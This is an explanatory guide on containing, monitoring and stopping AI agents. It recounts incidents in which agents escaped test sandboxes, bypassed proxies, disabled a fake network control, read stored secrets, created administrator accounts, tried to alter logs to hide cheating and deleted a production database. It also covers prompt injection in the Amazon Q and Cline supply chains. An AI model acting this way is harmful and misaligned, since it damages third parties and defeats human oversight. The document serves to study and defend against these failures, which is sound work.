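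The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. Trajectory redirected the site's name to the copy, but on 23 October some agents recognised it as a copy, found the real site's IP address and connected to it. Trajectory blocked the addresses they had used, but an agent found another. Trajectory then set its proxy to refuse direct connections, but an agent retrieved public pages from the site through an outside web-reading service. The agents also exchanged methods through a shared package cache, as OpenAI's agents had done.

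Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing the agents would have internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests and again impersonated people. Trajectory also ran agents in an environment with no network and a fake control that appeared to block the connection. These agents disabled the control in all three completed runs.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that three events occurred in October and that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch did not independently verify which models were involved, so Trajectory is the only source for identifying Gemini. Trajectory says it never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. It admits that it should have obtained Epoch's consent before the first test and had more protections in place, and it now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Geekweek's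 *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the researchers had to stop the tests.

The prompt was extreme, so these results are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. But engineers write milder versions of it, such as "keep going until all the tests pass". If one of those tests can't pass, the ticket company's agent has been told to keep trying to do something impossible.

The redirect and Anthropic's claim failed for different reasons. Anthropic's models mistook real systems for simulated ones, while Trajectory's agents discovered that the website was a copy and went after the original. Neither deception removed the need to close the connection.

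### State the targets and permitted actions

Once the earlier checks show what the agent can reach, the engineer can write a scope statement for the prompt. Anthropic wants every prompt to specify the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, including what is out of scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July test had no specific instruction against using the open internet or manipulating people.

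The ticket company's statement could read:

```
Task: Find out why checkout charges some customers the booking fee
twice, and fix it.

You may connect only to the staging database (db-4821), the checkout repository, the practice payment service and the package store. Do not connect to anything else, even if you think it is simulated or part of the task.

You may read and edit the checkout code, run its tests, and read and change bookings in the staging database. Do not create accounts, change permissions, publish anything, contact anyone outside the company, or use a credential you find.

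If something you need is missing or blocked, stop and report it.
If you reach a system that is not listed here, stop and report it.
You may finish without a fix.
```

The words "even if you think it is simulated" are there because of Anthropic's incidents. The rule on credentials covers what the PocketOS agent did with the token it found. The final line gives the agent an acceptable way to fail, which Trajectory's prompt denied its agents.

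The limits stated to the agent have to match those that the firewall and the tool policy enforce. If the statement lists a service as allowed but the firewall blocks it, the agent will run into an unexpected block and may try to get around it. The engineer can keep the connection list and the firewall rules consistent by generating both from the same file. A mistake in that file would affect both, so a colleague should review it.

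The company can also test whether the agent obeys the stated limits. Trajectory's runs without a network suggest a safe method. The tester seals the sandbox and adds a dummy production database, with its password in a file the agent is likely to read. She then gives the agent a task that requires a missing file and watches whether it reports the problem or uses the password. The test can't harm anyone outside, and she can repeat it whenever the model or the prompt changes. The agent may behave better if it recognises the database as a dummy, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

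### How far instructions can serve as a boundary

OpenAI has the most encouraging evidence that instructions help. After the Hugging Face incident, it built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop to less than 1% of the baseline when the model used the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's Codex. That system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The baseline used the simpler, generic prompts that OpenAI gives its research models.

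A reduction of that size would be worth adding a few paragraphs of text. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the prompt may account for only part of the reduction. OpenAI also says only that the rate "can" drop this far, and it does not report the baseline. If 3% of 20,000 agents went out of scope before these changes, that would be 600 agents. Reducing that number to 1% of its original size would still leave six, which could share what they found.

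Stated limits also depend on the model judging whether they apply to what it is doing, and the models in Anthropic's incidents judged badly. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised a real company's systems. Mythos 5 identified the harm in advance and then found reasons to believe that it didn't apply. Nobody had given either model a clear scope statement, so the incidents don't show that they would have ignored one. Anthropic thinks a clear statement would probably have kept its models off the internet, but it had not tested this when it said so. The PocketOS agent did have explicit rules, and it still deleted the database.

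A clear instruction is the easiest way to influence choices that a firewall can't control. The ticket company's agent, for example, has to reach the code repository, and no network rule can block misleading comments there while allowing useful ones. Where a violation would do serious or lasting harm, the company also needs an enforced limit, chosen on the assumption that the agent will sometimes ignore the instruction.

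### Operational failure or alignment failure

People who study these incidents disagree about whether they were mainly operational failures (mistakes in how people set up and ran the tests) or alignment failures (models behaving in ways their developers did not want). In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures. It had told the models something false, and they had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Even then, it said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing the package fell short of ideal behaviour.

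By 31 August Anthropic had added two alignment issues to its explanation, which still included a failure of operational security. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence so that it can keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The emphasis changed partly because the August statement also covered the test by AISI, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain what the model did there.

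Irregular's account supports the operational explanation. Models from several developers attacked the same domain, which lacked common security practices, and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular concludes that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. This is reasonable for capabilities, since most leading models could have broken into such a site, but less convincing for behaviour, because being able to break in doesn't explain why a model continues after identifying the site as real. Irregular also has a reason to play down the incident because it supplied the environment, though so does Anthropic, which makes the models.

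Outside observers have put more weight on the models' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as following the same pattern, in which a model pursued its goal after its own reasoning had identified a problem. That description fits Mythos 5 well, but not Anthropic's internal research model, which stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

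Only one of those models stopped, although all of them had the same false information and an open connection. This difference is the best argument against a purely operational explanation, but the comparison covers six runs of three different exercises, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from it. Closing the connection would have protected the three organisations whatever the models were inclined to do, so poor alignment doesn't excuse whoever sets up a test for leaving the connection open.

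Anthropic has also looked for causes in training. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked third parties. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can produce this behaviour. It does not show that this caused the July incidents, though Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to them.

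At the end of August, Anthropic did not yet know how well its models had understood that they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. To find out, it was rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and examining their internal states. If the models were mistaken, accurate prompts and exact lists of targets should prevent much of the problem. If they knew and carried on, a better prompt would help less, and the ticket company would have to rely more on its network limits.

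## Moving an agent's work into systems that trust it

The ticket company's agent has repaired the checkout code on a virtual machine with almost no network access. Some customers will keep paying the booking fee twice until the repair reaches the live website, so the agent's work has to leave that machine. Engineers call this promotion, which means moving code, configuration or other output from a non-production environment into one that more systems trust. The sandbox no longer limits the work after promotion. The agent's code can do whatever the build server can do when it runs there, and it can charge customers when it runs on the live website.

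An agent can leave behind several kinds of output that more powerful systems later use.

| Output | What uses it next | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The build server, then the live website | The code runs with their permissions |
| Packages | The build server | Installing a package can run code during the build |
| Build cache | Later builds, which reuse its files to save time | A release includes files that nobody reviewed |
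| Container image | The hosting platform, which starts it by name | The name leads to different content |
| Configuration | The deployment service | The service changes the wrong system |
| Test results | Whoever decides on the release | Faulty software appears to have passed |

Plain text belongs on the list too, because other agents read comments, documentation and prompt files and may follow instructions in them.

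### One repair, from staging to release

SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry framework for protecting software on its way to users. Version 1.2 added requirements for writing and reviewing source code to the earlier ones for building software. The booking-fee repair could pass through these checks as follows:

1. The agent sends its change to a separate branch of the repository. Its credential can't write to the main branch, from which the company releases software. Automated tests run on a disposable machine without release credentials.
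2. Two people review the change: the engineer who set the task and a colleague. If the agent edits the code after they approve it, the repository cancels their approval.
3. A clean machine fetches the approved version directly from the repository and builds it. It takes no files from the agent's machine or from a cache that test jobs can write to.
4. The build platform signs a record of what it built, from which version of the source and with which instructions. This record is the software's provenance.
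5. The deployment service checks the signature and compares the record with the repository, branch, instructions and build platform that the company expects. It also confirms that the software it received matches the record. Only then does it use the release credentials, which no earlier step can access.

The tests in the first step run the agent's code before anyone has read it. At Hugging Face, for example, nobody merged the draft change from OpenAI's agents, but the automated checks had already run code from it that sent a signal over the network.

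The second step needs a colleague because the engineer influences what the agent writes. SLSA warns that somebody who controls both a robot account and a personal account can approve their own changes. It therefore recommends that two people review changes written by robots, but it allows a permanent exception for a trusted robot, such as a program that updates dependencies, if no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. The ticket company shouldn't use this exception for its agent, since a stranger may be able to influence the agent's work through a bug report.

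SLSA's *Build* defines three levels for builds. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. This helps catch mistakes such as building from the wrong version, but anyone can easily forge the record. At Level 2, a hosted platform creates and signs the provenance. Level 3 also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps. The ticket company should use a platform that meets Level 3, because the agent's code runs during those steps. SLSA recommends Level 3 for most releases but says existing platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

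The list of expected values in the last step also needs protection. If the agent can edit it, the agent can make the deployment service accept a build from another branch. SLSA suggests requiring two people to approve changes to the list.

### Amazon Q's build token

In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive prompt into a public release of the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, the prompt told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources until the system was nearly in its factory state. The change entered the repository on 13 July and went out in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. Researchers raised the alarm on 23 July.

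AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the change to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the extension's build configuration. The attacker used the token to add the prompt to the official repository, and the release process automatically included it. The change reached the release because AWS trusted the build service to write to the repository and trusted the repository's contents when building the release.

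In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that the attacker got the token from the build environment. The service could automatically build changes proposed by outsiders, and the outsiders' code could access anything there. AWS has since made the token harder to extract, but it still advises customers not to build untrusted proposals automatically and to remove unnecessary write permissions.

None of the checks before release caught the harmful code, and customers were safe because the attacker had made a syntax error that stopped it from running. AWS initially said that the incident had not affected end users, as iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports, and later confirmed that it had distributed the code.

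Checking provenance alone would not have caught it either, because AWS's own process built the extension from the official repository. A read-only token would have kept the attacker from changing the repository, and mandatory review of every change could have stopped the prompt before release. AWS also suggested a filter that starts builds only for trusted users. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that such filters were too loose on four repositories AWS managed. A company that relies on a filter should therefore also remove the token's write access.

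### Cline's shared cache

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job in which Claude read new GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and Claude could run commands while handling it. The job had narrow repository permissions. It could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident.

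However, the job shared a build cache with the one that published Cline's nightly test versions. Khan (2026), the security researcher who discovered the problem, reported in *Clinejection* that a stranger could mislead the issue-handling agent, use it to tamper with the cache, and reach the publishing credentials when the nightly job loaded the altered files. On a map like the ticket company's, the cache would add an arrow from the issue-handling agent to the release process.

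The nightly credentials were as powerful as the production ones. Khan found that two extension marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher, so a token for the nightly extension also worked for the main one. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for nightly and production versions of its command-line tool. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate package name, with credentials that worked only for that package.

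Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply, and made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it checked afterward showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

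On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool. This version also installed openclaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. It was available for about eight hours, and Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline found no other unauthorised releases.

This release reached users through a trusted npm token. The publisher could plausibly have got the token through the shared cache, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Khan saw signs of cache tampering in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February, but could not tell whether it had started with the issue-handling agent.

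Cline had told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval. That requirement did not stop the unauthorised release, because anyone with the token could publish to npm without going through Cline's release process. Cline has since removed caches from every job that handles publishing credentials and replaced the permanent npm token with short-lived ones. It now tests whether a revoked credential still works. The ticket company should do the same after each revocation.

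### A trusted name for a different image

The agent that put its own image under a trusted CyberGym name in OpenAI's mirror had the task of breaking into another container. If that container had started from the substituted image, the agent would have controlled it and could have completed the task. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the image.

A container image usually has a tag, a readable name such as "checkout:approved" that points to particular content. Anyone who can change what the tag points to can replace the content without changing the name. To prevent this, the ticket company can identify the image by its cryptographic hash, the fingerprint mentioned earlier.

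A hash function such as SHA-256 calculates a 256-bit number from a file's contents. Let *x* be the image that the clean machine built, and let *h* = H(*x*) be its hash in the signed provenance. When the deployment service receives an image *y*, it calculates H(*y*) and accepts the image only if

H(*y*) = *h*.

There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values, so a different image has practically no chance of matching by accident. The company should avoid older functions such as MD5, for which an attacker can create two files with the same hash.

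| What the service requests | Before the substitution | After the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| "checkout:approved" | The approved image | The agent's image, which the service runs |
| The image with hash *h* | The approved image | The agent's image, which the service rejects |

The service has to calculate the hash itself and get the expected value from somewhere the agent can't write to. If the image and its expected hash are in a cache the agent controls, the agent can replace them together. The company also has to record the hash before anyone can tamper with the image, since a hash taken after tampering would match the altered image.

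Hashes make updates less convenient. A service that always requests the latest image gets security fixes automatically, but one that requests a specific hash keeps running the old image until somebody approves a new one. The ticket company should accept this delay for anything that runs in production. It can let an agent propose the new hash, as long as the proposal goes through the same review as a code change.

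Hashes can also help after an incident. AWS published the hash of the bad Amazon Q version so customers could identify exact copies under any file name. It also told them to replace modified copies, which the hash would not find. Cline used hashes to confirm that the main program in its unauthorised release was unchanged, but the added installation instruction was in another file. A company therefore has to check the hash of the whole package, not just the main program.

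### When the provenance is correct and the software is harmful

In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. Appwrite's *The TanStack npm attack* reports 84 such versions across 42 packages, all published to npm within six minutes. SLSA (2026) says all 84 had valid provenance, which correctly named the official repository and release workflow. The attackers' code had entered that workflow through a tampered cache, taken its short-lived publishing token and published the packages directly.

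SLSA acknowledges that valid provenance did not protect against this attack. According to TanStack's own analysis, quoted by AppSec Santa (2026), this publishing method has "no per-publish review". Once a project has set it up, any code in the release workflow can obtain a publishing token.

Cline had moved to the same method after its February incident. Short-lived tokens don't protect a release workflow that is already running an attacker's code. Cline also decided to remove caches from that workflow, which deals with the route attackers used at TanStack. A company can add protection by publishing from a separate job that runs none of the project's code and waits for a person to approve the release. The build job can then run the agent's code without being able to publish.

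Level 3 is meant to prevent this kind of interference, and SLSA requires platforms to isolate build caches. But the signature on a provenance record doesn't prove that the platform meets Level 3, so the company has to check the platform separately.

Even with a well-protected platform, SLSA doesn't cover the quality of the code or the intentions of its producer. Accurate provenance for the malicious package that Claude published on PyPI would have shown where it came from, but wouldn't have made it safe to install. Software can also have a high SLSA level while containing packages with no protection, because the level doesn't cover dependencies. The SLSA project is drafting separate requirements for how organisations take in other people's packages.

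### Reviewing more changes than people can read

Review can catch harmful code that has correct provenance, but only if reviewers have time to understand it. Suppose the ticket company runs eight agents and each proposes ten changes a day. If two people must each spend 20 minutes on every change, the reviews take about 53 hours a day, nearly seven people's full working time. With only two reviewers, each has six minutes per change, even if they do nothing else.

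SLSA can require two approvals but does not address reviewers who approve changes without reading them, or changes written to look harmless. If a team merges 60 changes an hour, the main branch changes every minute, and a reviewer's comparison with it soon goes out of date. SLSA lets large organisations collect approved changes in a temporary branch and merge them together at longer intervals. This keeps the main branch stable for longer, but people still have to read just as many changes, and nobody has reviewed the combined result. Two repairs that each work alone may charge the customer twice when combined, so the company should test the combined version too.

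Exempting supposedly safe files from review saves time but can let harmful changes through. SLSA gives the example of a malicious program disguised as a documentation file, which skips review because the rules exempt documentation. With agents, the file doesn't have to contain a program. The Amazon Q attacker's payload was a prompt in plain English.

The ticket company can instead limit how many unreviewed changes each agent may have open, and make agents wait once they reach the limit. This slows the agents, but the delayed changes could not safely reach production any sooner. The company can also require small changes and reject edits unrelated to the task, such as reformatting a file, which would make it hard for a reviewer to find the one line that matters.

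### Tests written by the agent

An agent that misunderstands a fault may write a test with the same misunderstanding. Suppose the double charge affects both card payments and gift vouchers, but the agent notices only the card payments. It fixes those and writes a test for them, which passes even though customers with vouchers still pay the fee twice. Running the test on a clean machine confirms that the pass is genuine but does not reveal the voucher problem.

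Automatic measures of test quality can miss this as well. SLSA's example of a required check is that tests run at least 95% of the code, but a test can run every line of the fee calculation and still check for the wrong total.

The engineer should therefore write at least one test from the customers' complaints before the agent starts, and store it where the agent can't edit it. This test should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If the agent wants to change or delete an existing test, a reviewer should look at that change separately, since the change may be the only reason the other tests pass. The agent can still write tests, and some may cover cases the engineer missed. But before release, somebody who knows how the company charges for tickets should work out the correct totals for a few bookings by hand, including one with a voucher, and compare them with what the new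 checkout charges.

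## Monitoring, stopping and restarting agents

Any of the limits described so far can fail while an agent is running, and the ticket company needs to notice before a customer or a stranger does. Records help only if someone with the authority to stop the run reads them in time. OpenAI received a relevant alert two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but let the run continue. Anthropic had records of its earliest incident for about three months before anyone searched them.

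### What to record

The ticket company should keep four records of each run, because each contains something the others lack.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and the model's reasoning | The harness | What the agent requested and the reason it gave | What a program does once the harness has started it |
| Host activity | Monitoring software outside the sandbox | Programs started, files opened, administrator rights gained | Events on other machines |
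| Network traffic | The firewall and proxy | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Encrypted content, and where an intermediate service sends a request next |
| Credential use | The system that accepts the credential | Which credential did what, and from which address | The reason, and which agent it was if several share the credential |

Suppose the agent writes a test for the checkout code and asks the harness to run it. The test reads an engineer's old repository token from a forgotten file and uses it to create an account. The tool-call record contains the test's code and the command that started it, but not what happened when it ran. Host monitoring shows the test opening the file. The firewall records an encrypted connection to the repository, which the agent is allowed to contact. Only the repository's log shows that someone used the engineer's token to create an account. Investigators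 can match these entries by time and address if all the machines have accurate clocks.

The repository's log matters even more if the agent uses the token from a machine elsewhere, because the company's own monitoring can't cover that machine but the repository still records each use. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials this way after taking over a customer's container at Modal.

SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends also saving the agent's configuration and a record of who delegated what authority to it. The company has to save both during the run. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that a model may produce different output under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident later. SC Media also advises sending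 agent records to the security tools a company already uses, because a separate system tends to go unwatched.

### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. On 19 July, however, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool.

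The ticket company should send each record to a separate account as the agent works. The sandbox may add entries there but can't read, change or delete them. The company should keep the monitoring system's passwords out of the secrets store that the build server reads. It also needs an alert for when records stop arriving, because a gap could mean either that monitoring has failed or that the agent is idle.

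### How OpenAI responded to its alerts

OpenAI's alerts came from different records, and for three weeks nobody connected them.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A program was trying many network ports in the research environment | Traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | The package mirror failed, and responders found an unauthorised user and plugins that could run commands | Took the mirror offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
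| 7 July | | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The mirror's cloud accounts were making unusual requests | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Credentials the agents had taken matched ones Hugging Face had replaced | Blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut the containers' network access |

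On 27 June the responders correctly identified the source of the traffic but let the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. Hacking exercises normally produce port scans, so the alert may have looked like part of the test, but these agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network. Anthropic now wants evaluators to give their monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

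When Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI first thought it might be a victim. The connection between the agents and the breach emerged on 20 July, after responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and OpenAI's mirror appeared by name in its investigation.

Even the last alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, came five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In that time the agents read the 956 secrets, took control of a machine underneath their container and created a new administrator account.

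Anthropic had a different problem, because it received no alert. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. As a result, it did not discover its three incidents, which began in April, until July.

### What a sample would have found

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic eventually reviewed reached real systems, or one in 23,501. The earlier formula for repeated attempts also applies to sampling. If a company reads a random share *f* of its transcripts, the chance of including at least one of *k* bad runs is

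1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

Anthropic has not published the size of its earlier samples, but the formula gives the odds for any size. Four of the six runs came from one incident and the other two incidents had one run each, so a sample was much less likely to include all three incidents.

| Share read | Transcripts | Chance of including any of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
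| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Under 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% | 23% |
| 100% | 141,006 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that whoever reads a bad transcript recognises the problem. Sampling works well for problems that occur in one run in ten. If a problem occurs in one run in 20,000 and may harm another company, a program has to check every run. This is practical, since Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its search. But a review after the run can't undo the first intrusion. Anthropic has therefore built a classifier that monitors the model as it works, looking for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

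### False alarms

Checking every run creates a different problem, which is false alarms. Suppose a program catches all six bad runs but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers get 1,410 false alarms, and only one flag in 236 is real. At ten minutes per flag, the false alarms take 235 hours to review. If the program wrongly flags only 0.1%, there are 141 false alarms, which take about 24 hours, and one flag in 25 is real.

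People who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one may start dismissing every alarm. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Narrower detection rules would reduce the workload, but according to SC Media, they miss failures nobody has seen before.

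If a sandbox is supposed to be sealed, a connection to an outside address has almost no innocent explanation, and a simple rule can detect it without judging the agent's intentions. Such a rule would probably have caught all three of Anthropic's incidents. The ticket company can also plant a decoy password that opens nothing and that no task requires, so any attempt to use it would be suspicious. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind.

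Stopping a test run also does little harm. If a program had stopped 1% of Anthropic's runs by mistake, Anthropic would have had to repeat 1,410 of them, and machines could have done most of that work. If the ticket company's eight agents each do ten tasks a day, the company has about 20,000 runs in a working year. A 1% false-alarm rate would then produce about four false alarms a week, few enough for an engineer to investigate each one properly.

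### The NIST, NSA and CISA practices

A genuine alert can mean anything from one blocked connection to a break-in at another company. In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, proposed terms for these events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although it may also apply to companies that use such agents. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this wording to an executive order on official language, so the term does not imply that the agents are superhuman.

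In an SI control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. These rules may be implicit, so a control incident can occur even if the prompt didn't state the limit. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the ticket agent found a working production password in staging and reported it without using it, that would probably be a near-miss.

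An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The PocketOS deletion would fit this definition, but the destructive prompt in Amazon Q would not, because an attacker planted it. Responders often can't tell instructed from uninstructed actions in the first hour, so the ticket company should stop the agent the same way in either case.

The guidance has ten practices in five stages. The table uses the guidance's own text for preparation and National Law Review's summary for the later stages.

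| Stage | Practice | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit access, and build ways to stop agents quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Set severity criteria, run drills and accept reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, harness, host and network, and plant decoys |
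| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, including refused tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | End affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild, repair and test the controls |
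| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties and volunteer other useful reports |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish details early where appropriate |

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their tasks need. They also recommend single-use infrastructure and a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They advise operators to restrict communication between agents and look for ways an agent could persist after its run, especially by copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or running a model unmonitored. The agencies expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently, which is a realistic assumption after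 July.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices overlook identity records and the outside organisations that agents harm. Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells services for detecting and investigating attacks on cloud systems. Mitiga could benefit if organisations collected and examined more identity records.

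He has a point about the records, because the monitoring practice, as National Law Review summarises it, covers the model, harness, host and network but does not list identity systems as a layer. In the example of the old repository token, monitoring those four layers would have missed the only log that showed what the token did. Elsewhere, the guidance recommends least privilege, and ExecutiveGov notes that it refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. The guidance also recommends revoking credentials that an agent has accessed, but a company can't revoke a credential if it doesn't know the agent used it.

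The criticism about outsiders is only partly fair, because NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to create a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents, and to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. However, these duties fall on the organisation running the agents. Hugging Face investigated its intrusion for days without knowing whose agents were responsible, and a victim in that position can't wait for the operator to notify it.

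NIST may fill some of this gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work that include evidence collection and the division of responsibilities. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants also discussed stronger governance of agents' accounts and credentials. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST may update its guidance on logs.

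### Who may stop a run

The ticket company should let any engineer on duty stop a staging run, without permission from whoever set the task. At worst this wastes an afternoon's work. Restarting after an incident should require a named person who isn't responsible for the task's deadline.

Some decisions are harder because staging shares services with production. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises listing a system's software identities in advance and preparing a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. The ticket company can switch off the agent's virtual machine at any time, but switching off the deployment service during a major ticket sale could prevent an urgent repair to the live website. The company should therefore decide beforehand who can order that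 shutdown.

OpenAI's monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. The run on 27 June continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have had to pause, because the scanning was real and the teams could not have shown that the alert was false.

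OpenAI describes the rule for alerts from its reasoning monitors, but the 27 June alert came from a security tool. A company that adopts the rule should apply it to every serious alert. It should also define "false" narrowly, so that responders can't dismiss an alert just because they know which test caused it.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result comes from a test in hindsight, and OpenAI already had a warning two weeks before the breach. The requirement to pause may therefore help more than another warning.

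A 30-minute response would have been fast enough on 19 July, since pausing the runs at 12:33 would have stopped them more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. It would have been too slow at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so a pause could come up to an hour after detection. For actions nobody can undo, the company needs an automatic block before the tool call runs. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the guidance also calls for shutdown policies that apply when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations if the people it pages do not respond.

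### Stopping more than the process

Ending the agent's process leaves its credentials, accounts and files in place. The ticket company could use this procedure:

1. Block the virtual machine's network connections from outside the machine, and tell the credential broker to refuse the agent's requests.
2. Suspend the machine and save a copy as evidence. Pause other agents that use the same model, task or shared services.
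3. Revoke every credential the agent received, created or could have read, and check that each service now refuses it.
4. Search every system the agent could reach for new accounts, keys, stored files, scheduled jobs and altered settings. Save copies, then remove them.
5. Tell the owners of any outside system the agent may have affected, even if the investigation isn't finished.

The second step is an exception to the rule of deleting a single-use machine after each run. OpenAI preserved the mirror's storage when it took the mirror offline on 5 July. The files it preserved from the outside platform later helped connect its agents to Hugging Face.

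The search can be a large job. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders terminated six groups of containers that its models had created, disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed the administrator accounts. They began rebuilding the compromised cluster and its database and storage. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down, but OpenAI later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. A company needs a list of where its agents run to be sure it has stopped them.

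Affected organisations need enough detail to search their own logs, including times, addresses, account names and the credentials involved. If the ticket agent misused the practice payment service, for example, the provider could check whether the same credential had worked on its live systems. The company should also give its partners a contact for reporting problems, since they may notice the agent first.

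### What must be true before restarting

On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt mirror failed. About 35 hours later, agents used another method to reach a public website through the mirror, so blocking the known flaws had not been enough.

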